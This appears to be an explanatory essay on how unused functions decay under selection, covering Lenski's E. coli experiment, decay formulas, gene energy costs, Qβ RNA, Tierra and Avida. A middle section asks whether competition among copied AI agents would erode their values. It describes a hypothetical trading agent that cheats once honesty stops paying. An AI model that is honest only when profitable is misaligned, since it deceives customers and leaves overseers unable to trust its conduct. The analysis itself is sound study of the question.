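# Loss of Unused Functions in Evolution Experiments and Whether Competition Would Strip AI Agents of Their Values

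## What it means for an unused function to decay

Populations of living things often lose abilities they have stopped using. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* on glucose as their only sugar. Within 2,000 generations all twelve had lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar they no longer encountered.

A similar question arises about AI agents, programs that pursue goals by taking actions with little supervision. Anyone who has such a program's files can copy it, and the copies may compete for computing power, money and customers. If honesty, curiosity or concern for people didn't help an agent multiply, would the copies keep these traits, or would the traits disappear as ribose use did? The answer depends on why unused functions disappear, how fast, and when they survive.

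### Replication, selection and chance

Evolution by natural selection requires things that make copies of themselves (replication), copies that resemble their originals (heredity), and differences among the originals that pass to the copies (variation). When some variants leave more copies than others, their share of the population grows, which biologists call selection. In bacteria, the copying is cell division, the inherited material is DNA, and new variation comes mostly from mutations, which are changes in the DNA.

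A generation is one round of copying, which in a growing bacterial culture is one doubling of the population. Fitness is how successfully a variant leaves descendants in a particular environment, compared with its competitors. It has little to do with health or versatility. A bacterium that can eat ten sugars has no advantage over one that can eat only glucose in a flask where glucose is the only sugar.

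Chance also changes how common a variant is, an effect biologists call genetic drift. If five of ten cells carry a variant and a random five of the ten survive, then about one time in ten at least four of the survivors will be carriers, and the variant's share will have risen from half to 80% or more by luck alone. If a random half of ten million cells survive instead, the share hardly changes. Drift is therefore strongest in small populations, and it increases in a bottleneck, when numbers fall sharply and a few individuals found the next generation.

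Mutations damage working genes far more often than they improve them, because there are many more ways to do damage. While a function matters, selection keeps removing the carriers of broken versions. Relaxed selection is the weakening or end of this removal. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Relaxed selection in the wild*, give the example of eyesight in lightless caves. They also warn that the selection acting on a trait is the sum of several forces, so the others remain when one is removed. A function can therefore lose its best-known use and still be useful. Steamer-ducks that no longer fly still use their wings as oars. Some bushcrickets that reproduce without mating have no need to hear a mate, yet they have kept their hearing, perhaps because it helps them avoid bats.

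### Three ways to lose a function

When a function stops helping its carriers reproduce, the phrase "use it or lose it" covers three different processes.

An unused function may be unselected in the strict sense, meaning that its presence or absence makes no difference to reproductive success in the current environment. Carriers of a broken version then reproduce as well as others, so damage builds up over the generations, a process known as mutation accumulation. The damage itself gives no advantage, so the broken version can take over only by drift or by what Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, calls genetic hitchhiking. In hitchhiking, the damage happens to be in a cell that also carries a helpful mutation and spreads with it.

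Or selection may oppose the function because carrying or running it takes resources away from reproduction. Lahti and colleagues describe mosquitoes that resist insecticide by making a modified nerve enzyme, which works less well than the normal one. Where nobody sprays, resistant mosquitoes are smaller than ordinary ones, less likely to survive the winter and more likely to be killed by predators. The disadvantage can depend on the environment. Young stickleback fish grow more slowly when they develop bony armour plates in fresh water, but not in salt water.

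A function that does not itself reduce fitness can also disappear if a mutation that harms it improves a trait under selection. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy. Mexico's blind cavefish may be an example. A stronger developmental signal in the embryo gives the fish more taste buds but also causes lens cells to die. If fish with more taste buds find more food in the dark, selection for taste buds would also lead to the loss of the eyes.

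The boundary between direct cost and side effect is not always clear. Lahti and colleagues point out that any cost can count as a negative link between the trait and fitness, which makes a costly eye look much like an eye that shares its genes with taste buds. Researchers also use the term "relaxed selection" differently. Lahti and colleagues apply it to all these cases, as long as some earlier support for the trait has weakened. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, reserve it for traits that selection has stopped acting on directly, and use "reversed selection" when selection turns against a trait.

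The three processes are still worth distinguishing because they lead to different forecasts. Suppose a family moves to a city where nobody needs a car. Their driving licences sit in a drawer at no expense, and will probably still be there in ten years unless someone mislays them. The car costs money every month, so the family will sell it soon, and sooner if the insurance is expensive. The garage costs almost nothing to keep, but it is the only spare room and the family wants a study. How long it lasts depends on how badly they want the study and whether the house has an attic they could use instead. Free insurance would lead them to keep the car, but it wouldn't affect what they do with the garage. Knowing only that the family had stopped driving would not be enough to predict any of these outcomes.

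Biologists use the same reasoning to predict how fast an unused trait will decay. Lahti and colleagues predict slow, gradual decay where loss is neutral and rapid decay where the trait significantly reduces fitness, including through antagonistic pleiotropy. They expect the slowest decay, or none, where a mutation cannot break the unused trait without harming a useful one that shares its machinery. When they wrote, they thought too few people had measured how much traits reduce fitness in nature, or the time since selection relaxed, to test these predictions properly. But they reported that most studies that had looked specifically for a role of selection in trait loss had found one, contrary to the older assumption that unused traits are neutral.

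Parts of a single defence can decay at different rates. Ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe in California have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost almost all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, yet they still recognise and harass snakes. Rayner and colleagues found many cases in which a behaviour outlasted the physical traits that went with it. They suggest this happens because animals perform a behaviour only in certain circumstances, so an unused one may be only a slight disadvantage, and because many behaviours share the same neural circuits. They add that nobody has yet tested the pattern quantitatively.

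Comparing separate populations helps to tell the processes apart. Neutral damage accumulates at random and in proportion to the mutation rate, so Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, treat extra losses in mutators as its clearest sign. A mutator is a lineage whose DNA repair has failed, which can raise its mutation rate about a hundredfold. When many populations lose the same function early and in parallel, biologists have usually attributed the loss to selection. But parallel loss alone doesn't show whether losing the function was itself beneficial or was a side effect of a mutation that helped in some other way. Testing this requires removing only that function from an otherwise unchanged organism and seeing whether it grows faster.

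### How an evolution experiment works

Field biologists usually arrive after a function has been lost and have to reconstruct the causes. With microbes, they can watch the loss happen. Many such studies have copied Lenski's experiment, which is still running. His *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* explains the routine, known as serial transfer. Each day someone moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, then stop growing until the next transfer. Each population grows a hundredfold between transfers, from about 5 million cells to about 500 million, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 generations. The daily transfer is a bottleneck, but 5 million cells are enough to keep genetic drift weak.

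A lineage gains share, without anyone selecting it, if its cells start growing sooner after the transfer or divide faster while the glucose lasts. Both happened. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the ancestor took about an hour to start growing in fresh medium, and its descendants evolved to start at once.

The experiment's design also determines which traits give no advantage. Lenski considered the main alternative, a chemostat (a vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow). It would have avoided the bottlenecks, but cells that cling to the glass escape the outflow, so sticking becomes an advantage unrelated to eating glucose. In serial transfer, those cells stay behind in the old flask.

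All twelve populations descend from the same strain and live in the same conditions, so if the same change appears in all of them, it is probably not an accident. Every 500 generations, or roughly every 75 days, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population at −80 °C. The cells survive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and study it beside its descendants, or restart a population from an earlier point. After a minority lineage died out in one flask, Lenski's group restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier dates, and the extinction did not recur in any of them.

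Thawed ancestors also give a direct way to measure fitness. Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, describe the usual procedure. They revive the evolved bacteria and the ancestor, give each a day alone in the experimental medium to adjust, then mix equal volumes in one flask. They count both kinds at the start and again after 24 hours. If *A* is the number of evolved cells and *B* the number of ancestral cells, with *i* for initial and *f* for final, relative fitness is

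*w* = ln(*A_f* / *A_i*) / ln(*B_f* / *B_i*)

Relative fitness, *w*, is the ratio of the number of times the two competitors double. If each begins with 2.5 million cells, and the evolved strain reaches 400 million while the ancestor reaches 100 million, the evolved strain has doubled about 7.3 times and the ancestor about 5.3 times, so *w* is about 1.38. In the population that Wiser and Lenski studied, fitness rose from 1 to about 1.8 over 50,000 generations. The measurements grew noisier as the gap widened, because fewer ancestral cells remained to count. They apply only to conditions in this flask and don't show how the evolved bacteria would fare on another sugar or in a gut.

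To count two kinds of cell in one mixture, the experimenters need to tell them apart. Six of the twelve populations began with the ability to use a sugar called arabinose and six without it. On a special plate, cells that can use arabinose form white colonies and the others form red ones. The flasks contain no arabinose, and this marker does not affect fitness there, so arabinose use is an unselected function that is easy to observe.

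One of those six populations kept its ability to use arabinose for about 80,000 generations, even though it had acquired a DNA-repair defect that raises its mutation rate. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment has reached 82,500 generations, and an earlier post on the same website by the laboratory manager, Alexa Morton, describes the loss. At 80,000 generations she found one red colony among a hundred or so white ones. At 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 all 54 were. Sequencing traced the loss to a single-letter change in the DNA. Since the change brought no benefit of its own, Morton inferred that it had hitchhiked with a helpful mutation. Neither ribose nor arabinose was in the flasks, yet ribose use disappeared forty times sooner.

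### Malthusian competition and the values of an AI agent

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations tend to grow until their food supply limits them. Biologists still attach his name to growth rates, and *Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli Harboring an Ancient Translation Protein* defines relative fitness as the ratio of two competitors' "Malthusian parameters". Malthusian competition is competition among agents that multiply until resources limit them, so that those that use the least on anything but multiplying gain share. The flasks are a pure case because glucose runs out every day, and a cell that uses resources for anything other than growth gets a smaller share of the next flask.

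Slower lineages die out because resources are limited. If every lineage could expand forever, a slower one would make up a shrinking share of the population but still grow in number. Once the total stops growing, one lineage can grow only if others shrink, so a lineage that stays slower shrinks until it is gone.

For AI agents, replication means making and running more copies of an agent. Heredity means that the copies keep its dispositions, and copying fidelity is how exactly they keep them. Variation can come from retraining, edits to an agent's instructions, or the agent's own changes to itself. Selection occurs when some variants get more computing power or users than others, and so are copied more. The argument that competition would strip AI agents of their values depends on whether real agents will meet these conditions.

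A capacity is something an agent can do, such as translate Latin or notice that a user is upset. A value is a stable disposition to pursue or avoid something, whether or not that helps the agent multiply. An agent can have either without the other. It may be able to write poetry but never do so unasked, or be disposed to protect people but be bad at it. Selection may affect capacities and values differently, since an idle capacity could use almost no resources, while a value influences how the agent spends its time and money.

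For values, we also need to distinguish wanting something for itself from wanting it as a means. Imagine two trading agents that both keep their promises. One does so because customers come back to honest traders, while the other would keep a promise that nobody could ever check. Their records look the same as long as honesty is profitable. When it stops being profitable, the first agent starts to cheat because it notices that honesty no longer brings in customers. It still wants customers, and nothing heritable about it has changed.

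Biologists make a similar distinction between losing a trait and not expressing it. Moose in regions without predators are less vigilant, as Lahti and colleagues note, but mothers who lose calves to returning wolves quickly become watchful again. They had kept the capacity for vigilance. In the same way, the trader that cheated would go back to keeping its word once honesty was profitable again. Competition could remove the other trader's honesty for good, because that trader loses sales by staying honest whenever cheating is more profitable. An agent that wanted only more copies of itself could still behave honestly wherever honesty brought in customers, so honest conduct among competing agents would not establish that any of them valued honesty.

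## How theory predicts the speed of loss

Population genetics, the mathematics of how variants become common or rare, can predict how fast an unused function should disappear. The prediction depends on how often mutations break the function and how much an organism benefits from losing it. Population size determines how far chance can make the actual speed differ from the prediction.

### When losing the function brings no advantage

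Let *u* be the loss-of-function rate, the chance per generation that a mutation disables the function in any one lineage. If broken versions reproduce as well as working ones, a fraction *u* of the remaining working copies breaks each generation, and on average nothing else changes the balance. After *t* generations the share still functional is

(1 − *u*)^*t* ≈ *e*^(−*ut*)

The share of the population that keeps the function shrinks exponentially, as radioactive material does, so half the population has lost it after *t* = ln 2 / *u* generations, where *u* is the rate of loss per generation. If *u* is one in a million, that takes about 690,000 generations. Lenski's bacteria, at 6.6 generations a day, would need almost 290 years.

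Population size, *N*, does not affect this average. Each generation produces *Nu* new broken copies, and a copy with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over, so *N* cancels and the function disappears at rate *u*. The pattern of loss does depend on *N*. In a large population, many broken versions accumulate side by side and the working share declines smoothly. In a small one, the function usually stays intact for a long time and then disappears when one broken version takes over by chance. In that case, *e*^(−*ut*) is the probability that the function still exists.

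Textbook results about such takeovers assume that each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises at the same place in the genome. *Frail Hypotheses in Evolutionary Biology* points out that this is often unrealistic. In a population of 100,000 animals, the same mutation could occur well over a hundred times while the first copy was still spreading. This problem doesn't affect the decay formula, because it counts all broken versions together, whichever mutation broke them.

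The formula assumes that mutations occur at random, whether or not the function is useful, and that *u* stays constant. It also ignores repair, since later mutations rarely reverse a particular break. The value of *u* depends on how many genes the function needs. If ten genes must all work and each breaks once in a million generations, the function breaks ten times as often as a single gene would, and half the population has lost it after 69,000 generations. Some functions depend on far more DNA. Certain bacteria survive starvation by forming spores, tough dormant cells that can last for years. Roughly 5% of the genome of one such species, *Bacillus subtilis*, serves this purpose, according to *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* (Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon, 2026).

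### When losing the function is an advantage

Now suppose that cells without the function grow slightly faster. Let *s* be the selection coefficient, here the proportional advantage per generation of a cell that has lost the function. If *p* is the share of such cells, the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*), known as the odds, grows by a factor of about *e*^*s* each generation. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by about *s* per generation:

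ln(*p_t* / (1 − *p_t*)) = ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) + *st*

If cells that have lost the function have a 0.1% advantage (*s* = 0.001) and start as one in a million, their log-odds begin at about −13.8. The log-odds reach zero, where half the cells have lost the function, after 13.8/0.001, or about 14,000 generations, which is fifty times faster than neutral loss.

This calculation follows the descendants of the first mutants only, but mutation keeps adding new ones. If *R* is the ratio of broken to working cells, each generation adds about *u*(1 + *R*) through mutation and *sR* through selection. Starting from a population in which every cell works, the time until half have lost the function is

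*t*½ = ln(2 + *s*/*u*) / (*s* + *u*)

With *s* = 0.001 and *u* one in a million, the answer is about 6,900 generations, half the earlier figure, because mutants that arise in the first thousand or so generations give selection a head start. With *s* = 0 the formula reduces to ln 2 / *u*. Some other values show how strongly a small advantage matters:

| Loss-of-function rate (*u*) | Advantage of losing the function (*s*) | Generations until half have lost it |
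|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | none | 690,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 230,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 920 |
| 1 in 10,000 (a mutator) | none | 6,900 |

The formulas for selected loss assume a constant environment, so that *s* doesn't change over time, and a population large enough for random effects to average out. They also assume that *s* is the same whether mutants are rare or common, which fails if the mutants depend on neighbours that still perform the function.

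### When luck overrides selection

A new mutant starts as a single cell, and even a cell with an advantage can die before it divides. Karakoç and colleagues use a standard formula for the chance that one new mutant eventually takes over:

*P* = 2*s* / (1 − *e*^(−2*Ns*))

Here *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much effect as it does in the real one. A population that repeatedly crashes has an effective size well below its usual size. When *Ns* is large, *P* is close to 2*s*, so a mutant with a 0.1% advantage succeeds only about once in 500 times. When *Ns* is much smaller than 1, selection has almost no effect on the mutant's fate, and *P* is close to 1/*N*, the same as for a mutation that gives no advantage or disadvantage.

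Selection therefore outweighs random drift only when a mutant's advantage exceeds about 1/*N*, where *N* is the effective population size. *The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter, gives this threshold for organisms with one copy of each gene, such as bacteria, and 1/(2*N*) for those with two. With a 0.1% advantage, a mutant in an effective population of 100 is only 1.1 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. In a population of 10,000 it is 20 times as likely, but loss is still slow. At a mutation rate of one in a million, a mutant that has lost the function appears about once in a hundred generations, and one in 500 of these mutants takes over, so the takeover begins after about 50,000 generations on average.

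Drift can also destroy a function that is still slightly useful. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* gives the example of a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1%. In an animal population with an effective size of 250, the mutation is 0.58 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. With an effective size of 2,500, it is 0.00045 times as likely.

### What a gene costs a cell

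The value of *s* depends partly on how much energy a cell gives up to keep an unused function. Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, estimated this in units of ATP, the molecule that cells break down to release energy. The textbook chapter, which builds on their work, divides the total into three levels: DNA, RNA and protein. A cell must copy the gene's DNA whenever it divides, and if the gene is active, the cell also makes RNA copies of it and uses them to build proteins. At each level the cell spends energy directly and also uses up raw materials that it could have burned for energy, a loss the chapter calls an opportunity cost.

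Suppose the gene uses *c* units of energy out of the *C* that a cell needs to build and maintain itself until it divides. The cell must gather proportionally more food before dividing, so losing the gene gives an advantage of about

*s* ≈ ln 2 × *c*/*C*

A bacterium with a volume of one cubic micrometre needs about 30 billion ATP to build itself. Copying 1,000 base pairs of DNA, about the length of one gene, uses roughly 100,000 ATP, or three millionths of the total. That fraction is well above the drift threshold in free-living bacteria, whose effective population sizes are typically around 100 million. In large animals, cells use so much more ATP and populations are so much smaller that drift can outweigh the disadvantage of copying far longer stretches of DNA.

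Selection can act extremely slowly even on an advantage large enough for it to affect. Even if every disabling mutation removed the whole gene, saving three millionths of the energy budget, loss would still take about 440,000 generations, compared with 690,000 if the loss were neutral.

A bacterium of this size contains about 1,700 copies of an average gene's protein. At 300 amino acids per copy and 30 ATP per amino acid, making them takes about 15 million ATP, which is about 0.05% of the cell's energy budget and 150 times what the gene's DNA requires. Deleting an average active gene would therefore bring an advantage of around 0.035%, and deleting one with 10,000 protein copies an advantage of about 0.2%. Deleting an unused gene that is already switched off saves hardly any energy, but if the cell is still making the gene's protein, the saving can be large enough for the gene to disappear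 within thousands of generations.

These energy figures are in dispute. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, a reply to Lynch, estimates that *E. coli* uses 0.28 ATP to make an average amino acid from glucose. Lynch and Marinov used a figure of about 23.5 ATP, 84 times as much. Joining each amino acid to a protein takes another 4 ATP. The lower figure greatly reduces the estimate of the total energy a cell needs, but it has less effect on the advantage of losing a gene, because *s* depends on the gene's share of the total. The reply's figures imply a total of about 6 billion ATP per cell, of which the average gene's protein would still take about 0.04%.

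A typical unused protein takes up much less of a cell's protein production than the average protein does. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* examined most of the proteins that *E. coli* makes while growing on glucose. Those with no measurable benefit had a median expression of 13 parts per million, so deleting a typical one of their genes would save roughly 0.001% of protein production. Together, genes without a detectable benefit accounted for 31% of protein production, or about 22% after allowing for genes that can stand in for one another. But a cell can't drop all of these genes at once. Each mutation removes one gene or a stretch of neighbouring genes, and selection can act only on the saving from that mutation.

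Some deletions give a far larger advantage than these averages suggest. The bacteria in *Selection-Driven Gene Loss in Bacteria* grew faster after large deletions at 3 of 11 random positions on the chromosome, with advantages between 1.7% and 5.4%. In a model based on those values, deletion mutants took over in under 1,000 generations. Saving DNA gives an advantage of only about two millionths per 1,000 base pairs, so a 1.7% advantage would require deleting some seven million base pairs, more than most bacterial genomes contain. Most of the gain must therefore come from no longer making certain proteins or from avoiding other harmful effects of the deleted genes.

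Sporulation is at the opposite extreme, because it takes a lot of energy but its genes use almost none when idle. Karakoç and colleagues calculate that making a spore and returning to growth takes almost 10 billion ATP, about a tenth of the energy a cell uses in one generation. Where food is always available, the cells don't switch the genes on, and the genes use energy only when their DNA is copied. Deletions are nearly three times rarer than changes to single DNA letters, but Karakoç and colleagues found that deleting about 1,000 letters saves enough energy for such deletions to accumulate faster than neutral single-letter changes. Selection can therefore favour losing even silent genes, though with savings this small one deletion would need tens of millions of generations to spread.

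### Telling the causes apart

The speed of a loss is not enough to determine its cause. In the table above, a function that has no effect on fitness in a mutator reaches the halfway point after 6,900 generations, and so does a function that lowers fitness by 0.1% in an ordinary lineage. *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) instead compared the timing of losses and the effect of the mutation rate.

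Neutral losses should accumulate at a steady rate, and faster in mutators. By the decay formula, if *u* is one in a million, about 2% of cells will have lost the function after 20,000 generations, compared with 86% in a mutator with a hundred times the rate. Under neutral loss, replicate populations should not tend to lose the same function at the same time, unless mutations break that function unusually often.

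When functions are lost as a side effect of adaptation, the number lost is roughly the number of beneficial mutations that have spread, multiplied by the share of them that also damage an unused function. Populations new to an environment usually improve quickly and then slow down, so most of the damage should come early. In Lenski's flasks, the rate of improvement eventually fell to almost one-thirtieth of its initial value. Replicate populations should often lose the same functions, since those adapting to the same conditions often benefit from the same kinds of mutation.

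Parallel losses can also occur when an unused function directly lowers fitness, but their timing depends on *s*. A function that lowers fitness by 1% would vanish early even from a population that had otherwise stopped improving, while one that lowers it by 0.01% would last for tens of thousands of generations.

Mutators are a good test only if they adapt at about the same speed as other lineages. If they adapted faster, their extra beneficial mutations would bring extra side effects, and they would lose more functions under either explanation. Cooper judged that the rates of adaptation were similar enough in the populations he studied.

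Hitchhiking makes it harder to tell why a function was lost. Suppose 1% of a population carries a neutral broken gene when a strongly beneficial mutation arises in one cell. If the cells never exchange genes, there is a 1% chance that the mutation lands in a cell with the broken gene, which then spreads through the whole population. Otherwise, the broken gene disappears. Its average share across many populations stays at 1%, so hitchhiking doesn't speed up neutral loss overall. But any single loss will coincide with a burst of adaptation, as it would if the beneficial mutation had itself broken the gene.

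The routes can also combine. If a gene slightly reduces fitness, a mutation that breaks it may spread both because it is slightly beneficial and because it occurs in the same cell as a much more beneficial mutation. Cooper proposed this kind of explanation for the loss of ribose use. For the wider loss of unused functions in the same twelve populations, he considered side effects more important than mutation accumulation, but Leiby and Marx later concluded the opposite.

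### Functions needed only rarely

The formulas so far assume that the environment never changes, but many functions are useless for long periods and then suddenly essential, as spores are when food runs out. A need that is a thousand generations away does not help a lineage keep the ability to make spores. The lineage benefits only if some of its members still have the ability when conditions change.

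Masel, King and Maughan modelled this case in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007). In their model, disasters occur at an average rate of θ per generation, and each one kills every individual without the function, resetting their share of the population to zero. Between disasters, mutations break the function at rate *m* (the *u* of the earlier formulas), and losing it brings an advantage *s*. The function disappears for good only if, at some point between two disasters, no individual still has it.

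In an unchanging environment, the time τ that a population takes to lose an unused function depends mainly on the term 1/(*m* + *s*/2), where *m* is the mutation rate and *s* is the strength of selection. The larger of mutation and selection therefore largely determines the speed of loss. Population size enters only through its logarithm, which doubles when the population grows from a thousand individuals to a million.

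A single population keeps the function for at least 100 million generations on average if τ is more than 18/θ, which is 18 times the average gap between disasters. This holds when the population is large enough to produce more than one new mutant per generation and to experience disasters often on the timescale of *N* generations. With a mutation rate of one in a million and no fitness cost, τ is on the order of a million generations, so a disaster every 55,000 generations would be enough, or one every 23 years at the pace of Lenski's flasks. A 0.1% fitness cost reduces 1/(*m* + *s*/2) from a million generations to about 2,000, so disasters would have to come roughly 500 times as often. In a species divided into several subpopulations, τ only has to exceed 1.3 times the average gap.

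The result depends on disasters that kill every individual without the function. A milder change would leave some of them alive, and their lineages could begin spreading again from a larger share of the population. The model also would not fit an agent that could foresee the next disaster, because it could protect an ability it did not currently need.

Even regular use may not preserve a function if another environment is more common than the one that requires it. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* (Draghi, 2021) simulated populations of 10,000 organisms, each with 100 places in its genome that affected performance in a common environment and another 100 that affected performance in a rare one. No mutation helped in one environment and harmed in the other, so perfect performance in both was possible. The populations started equally poorly adapted to each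 environment.

When three-quarters of encounters were with the common environment, a mutation that raised fitness by 1% there had an average advantage of about 0.75%, compared with 0.25% for a mutation equally beneficial in the rare one. Performance in the rare environment therefore improved more slowly. Without recombination (the exchange of genes between individuals), improvement was slower still because of clonal interference, in which lineages with improvements for the rare environment competed against lineages with more valuable improvements for the common one.

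Draghi also let the organisms evolve an aversion to the rare environment. An organism that rejected it had a 25% chance of dying before it found another place to settle. Avoiding the rare environment became advantageous once organisms performed about 1.44 times as well in the common one. All 400 populations without recombination became specialists, as did 204 of 400 with free recombination. The specialists then seldom settled in the rare environment, so selection on performance there almost stopped. Because harmful mutations outnumbered helpful ones, that performance could fall below its starting level.

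In simulations with equal mutation effects and a fixed ratio of environments, populations that specialised stayed specialised, even though a generalist that did well in both environments would have outcompeted them. To recover, a lineage had to accumulate many improvements for an environment it was avoiding, and those improvements brought no benefit until it stopped avoiding that environment. Crowding in the common environment reduced the number of specialist populations but did not eliminate them. The simulations show that a function can erode in this way, but not how often this happens in nature.

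## Self-copying RNA and self-copying programs

The formulas for loss need mutation rates and reductions in fitness that are hard to measure in living things, where a gene may have unknown uses. With RNA in a test tube or programs in a computer, the experimenter decides what helps a molecule or program multiply and can then watch which parts disappear.

### A viral RNA that only had to multiply

Qβ is a virus that infects *E. coli*. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with 4,217 letters according to *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation*. One gene codes for a protein that attaches the virus to a bacterium and later bursts the cell, another for the virus's coat, and a third for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. The bacterium supplies the rest of the enzyme.

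In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) copied Qβ RNA outside the bacterium. They put the RNA in a tube with the ready-made copying enzyme and the four building blocks of RNA for 20 minutes, then moved a small sample into a fresh tube of enzyme and building blocks. They repeated the transfer 74 times. To favour the fastest-multiplying molecules, they shortened the reactions in steps, down to 5 minutes for the last 22 transfers. An RNA that took too long to copy would leave few copies in the sample moved to the next tube.

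After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the ninth, the experimenters could find no full-length molecules, and the main product continued to shrink in steps. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. Each transfer diluted the RNA about twelvefold, so if every reaction restored roughly the same amount, the RNA doubled about 3.6 times per transfer. It would then have lost infectivity within some 15 doublings and gone through about 270 doublings in the whole experiment.

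The viral genes were useless in the tube, where there was nothing to infect, no machinery to turn genes into proteins, and a ready supply of the one protein the RNA needed. But the enzyme still had to copy every letter of those genes, so a molecule without them was finished sooner. If copying time is proportional to length, deleting a tenth of the molecule cuts copying time by a tenth, which gives an advantage of about 7% per doubling. That is tens of thousands of times the advantage a bacterium gains by dropping a silent gene.

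The final RNA made new copies 15 times as fast as the original. Its shorter length, 17% of the original's, would by itself account for a sixfold increase. The rest came from the enzyme producing 2.6 times as much RNA in a given time, and Mills and colleagues inferred that the evolved molecule also worked better with the enzyme. Some of the sequence had to remain, because random fragments of Qβ RNA don't replicate. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three genes but kept the sequence the enzyme uses to recognise its template.

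Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put the final molecule at 550 letters, down from an estimated 3,600, but popular accounts often exaggerate the shrinkage. *Viruses and Evolution*, for instance, reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 letters to 218 in 74 generations. In fact, 74 was the number of transfers, and the 218-letter molecule is a different RNA that the same enzyme can copy, which Mills and others sequenced some years later.

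The result has held up with other starting materials. Thirty years later, chemists repeated the design with a 220-letter piece of HIV's genome and a different set of copying enzymes. After only two transfers, molecules of 48 and 54 letters had appeared, and over the next thirty transfers they displaced the original. The chemist Manfred Eigen found that the Qβ enzyme could produce self-copying RNA even when given only building blocks and no RNA to copy. According to *Viruses and Evolution*, this RNA evolved into a form similar to the shrunken Qβ molecule.

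### Changing what the tube supplies

Levisohn and Spiegelman tested whether selection could change anything about the RNA besides its speed under ideal conditions. They started again from full Qβ RNA but supplied only 2% of the usual amount of one building block. After ten transfers they took the best variant, halved the supply to 1%, and continued for 40 more. At the 1% level, the resulting RNA doubled every 1.16 minutes, while a variant they had selected only for fast growth with plentiful supplies took 1.81 minutes.

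The two variants had practically the same length and composition, so the new one hadn't adapted by using less of the scarce building block. It also did better when any of the other three was scarce, and Levisohn and Spiegelman suspected that it folded differently and so changed how the enzyme worked. In another experiment, they selected for growth in the presence of a faulty building block that slows copying, and the doubling time in its presence fell from 4.1 minutes to 2.0. Evidently a very short RNA can still evolve new abilities. But none of these conditions made the viral genes useful, and the variants stayed short.

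RNA keeps the gene for its copying enzyme only in a tube where RNA without the gene is at a disadvantage. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* uses such a system. The tube contains the machinery for making proteins but no finished copying enzyme, so the RNA can be copied only if some of it carries the gene. Researchers call the RNAs that carry it hosts. Parasites are shorter RNAs that have lost the gene and depend on enzyme made from the hosts' genes.

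If everything were mixed together, parasites would have the same access to the enzyme as hosts and would be copied faster. The researchers therefore divide the solution into droplets in oil, where an enzyme can copy only the RNA in its own droplet. Parasites multiply only in droplets that also contain a host. In one experiment, the researchers started with two kinds of host and one parasite and put them through 27 rounds, each with five hours of copying followed by a fivefold dilution and remixing. As the paper's title suggests, they are interested in how one type of self-copying RNA could develop into a network of several.

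These experiments establish causes unusually well because the experimenters choose every ingredient, but they can't show how often the same conditions occur elsewhere. In the wild, a Qβ virus that lost its coat gene couldn't reach the next bacterium on its own, so the genes that vanished in four transfers in the lab have lasted in nature.

### Tierra

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built a similar contest in software, called Tierra. Short programs in a block of computer memory copied themselves, with occasional random errors, and competed for space and running time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. One routine measured the program's length, and another copied it into free memory.

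Programs of 45 instructions that lacked the copying routine soon appeared. They depended on running a neighbour's copying routine, so, like the RNA parasites, they could reproduce only while other programs kept it. Other programs became shorter but could still copy themselves unaided, and the shortest of these had 22 instructions.

Short programs needed fewer steps to copy themselves. How much this helped them depended on how Ray divided the running time. If every program received an equal share, a short one finished more copies. If the share was proportional to length, a long program received the extra time it needed, and being short no longer helped.

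### Gaining and losing computations in Avida

Avida, a later system, rewards self-copying programs for doing tasks other than copying. Each program runs on its own simulated processor. When the population is full, each new copy replaces an existing program, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to spread. A program can get extra running time by reading numbers from its environment and returning the correct result of a logic operation, much as a bacterium gets energy by digesting a sugar.

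The hardest of the nine operations in the main experiments is EQU, short for "equals". Given two binary numbers, it returns a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ, so 0101 and 0011 give 1001. Avida's only built-in logic instruction is NAND, or "not and". To compute EQU, a program needs at least 19 instructions, including at least five NANDs.

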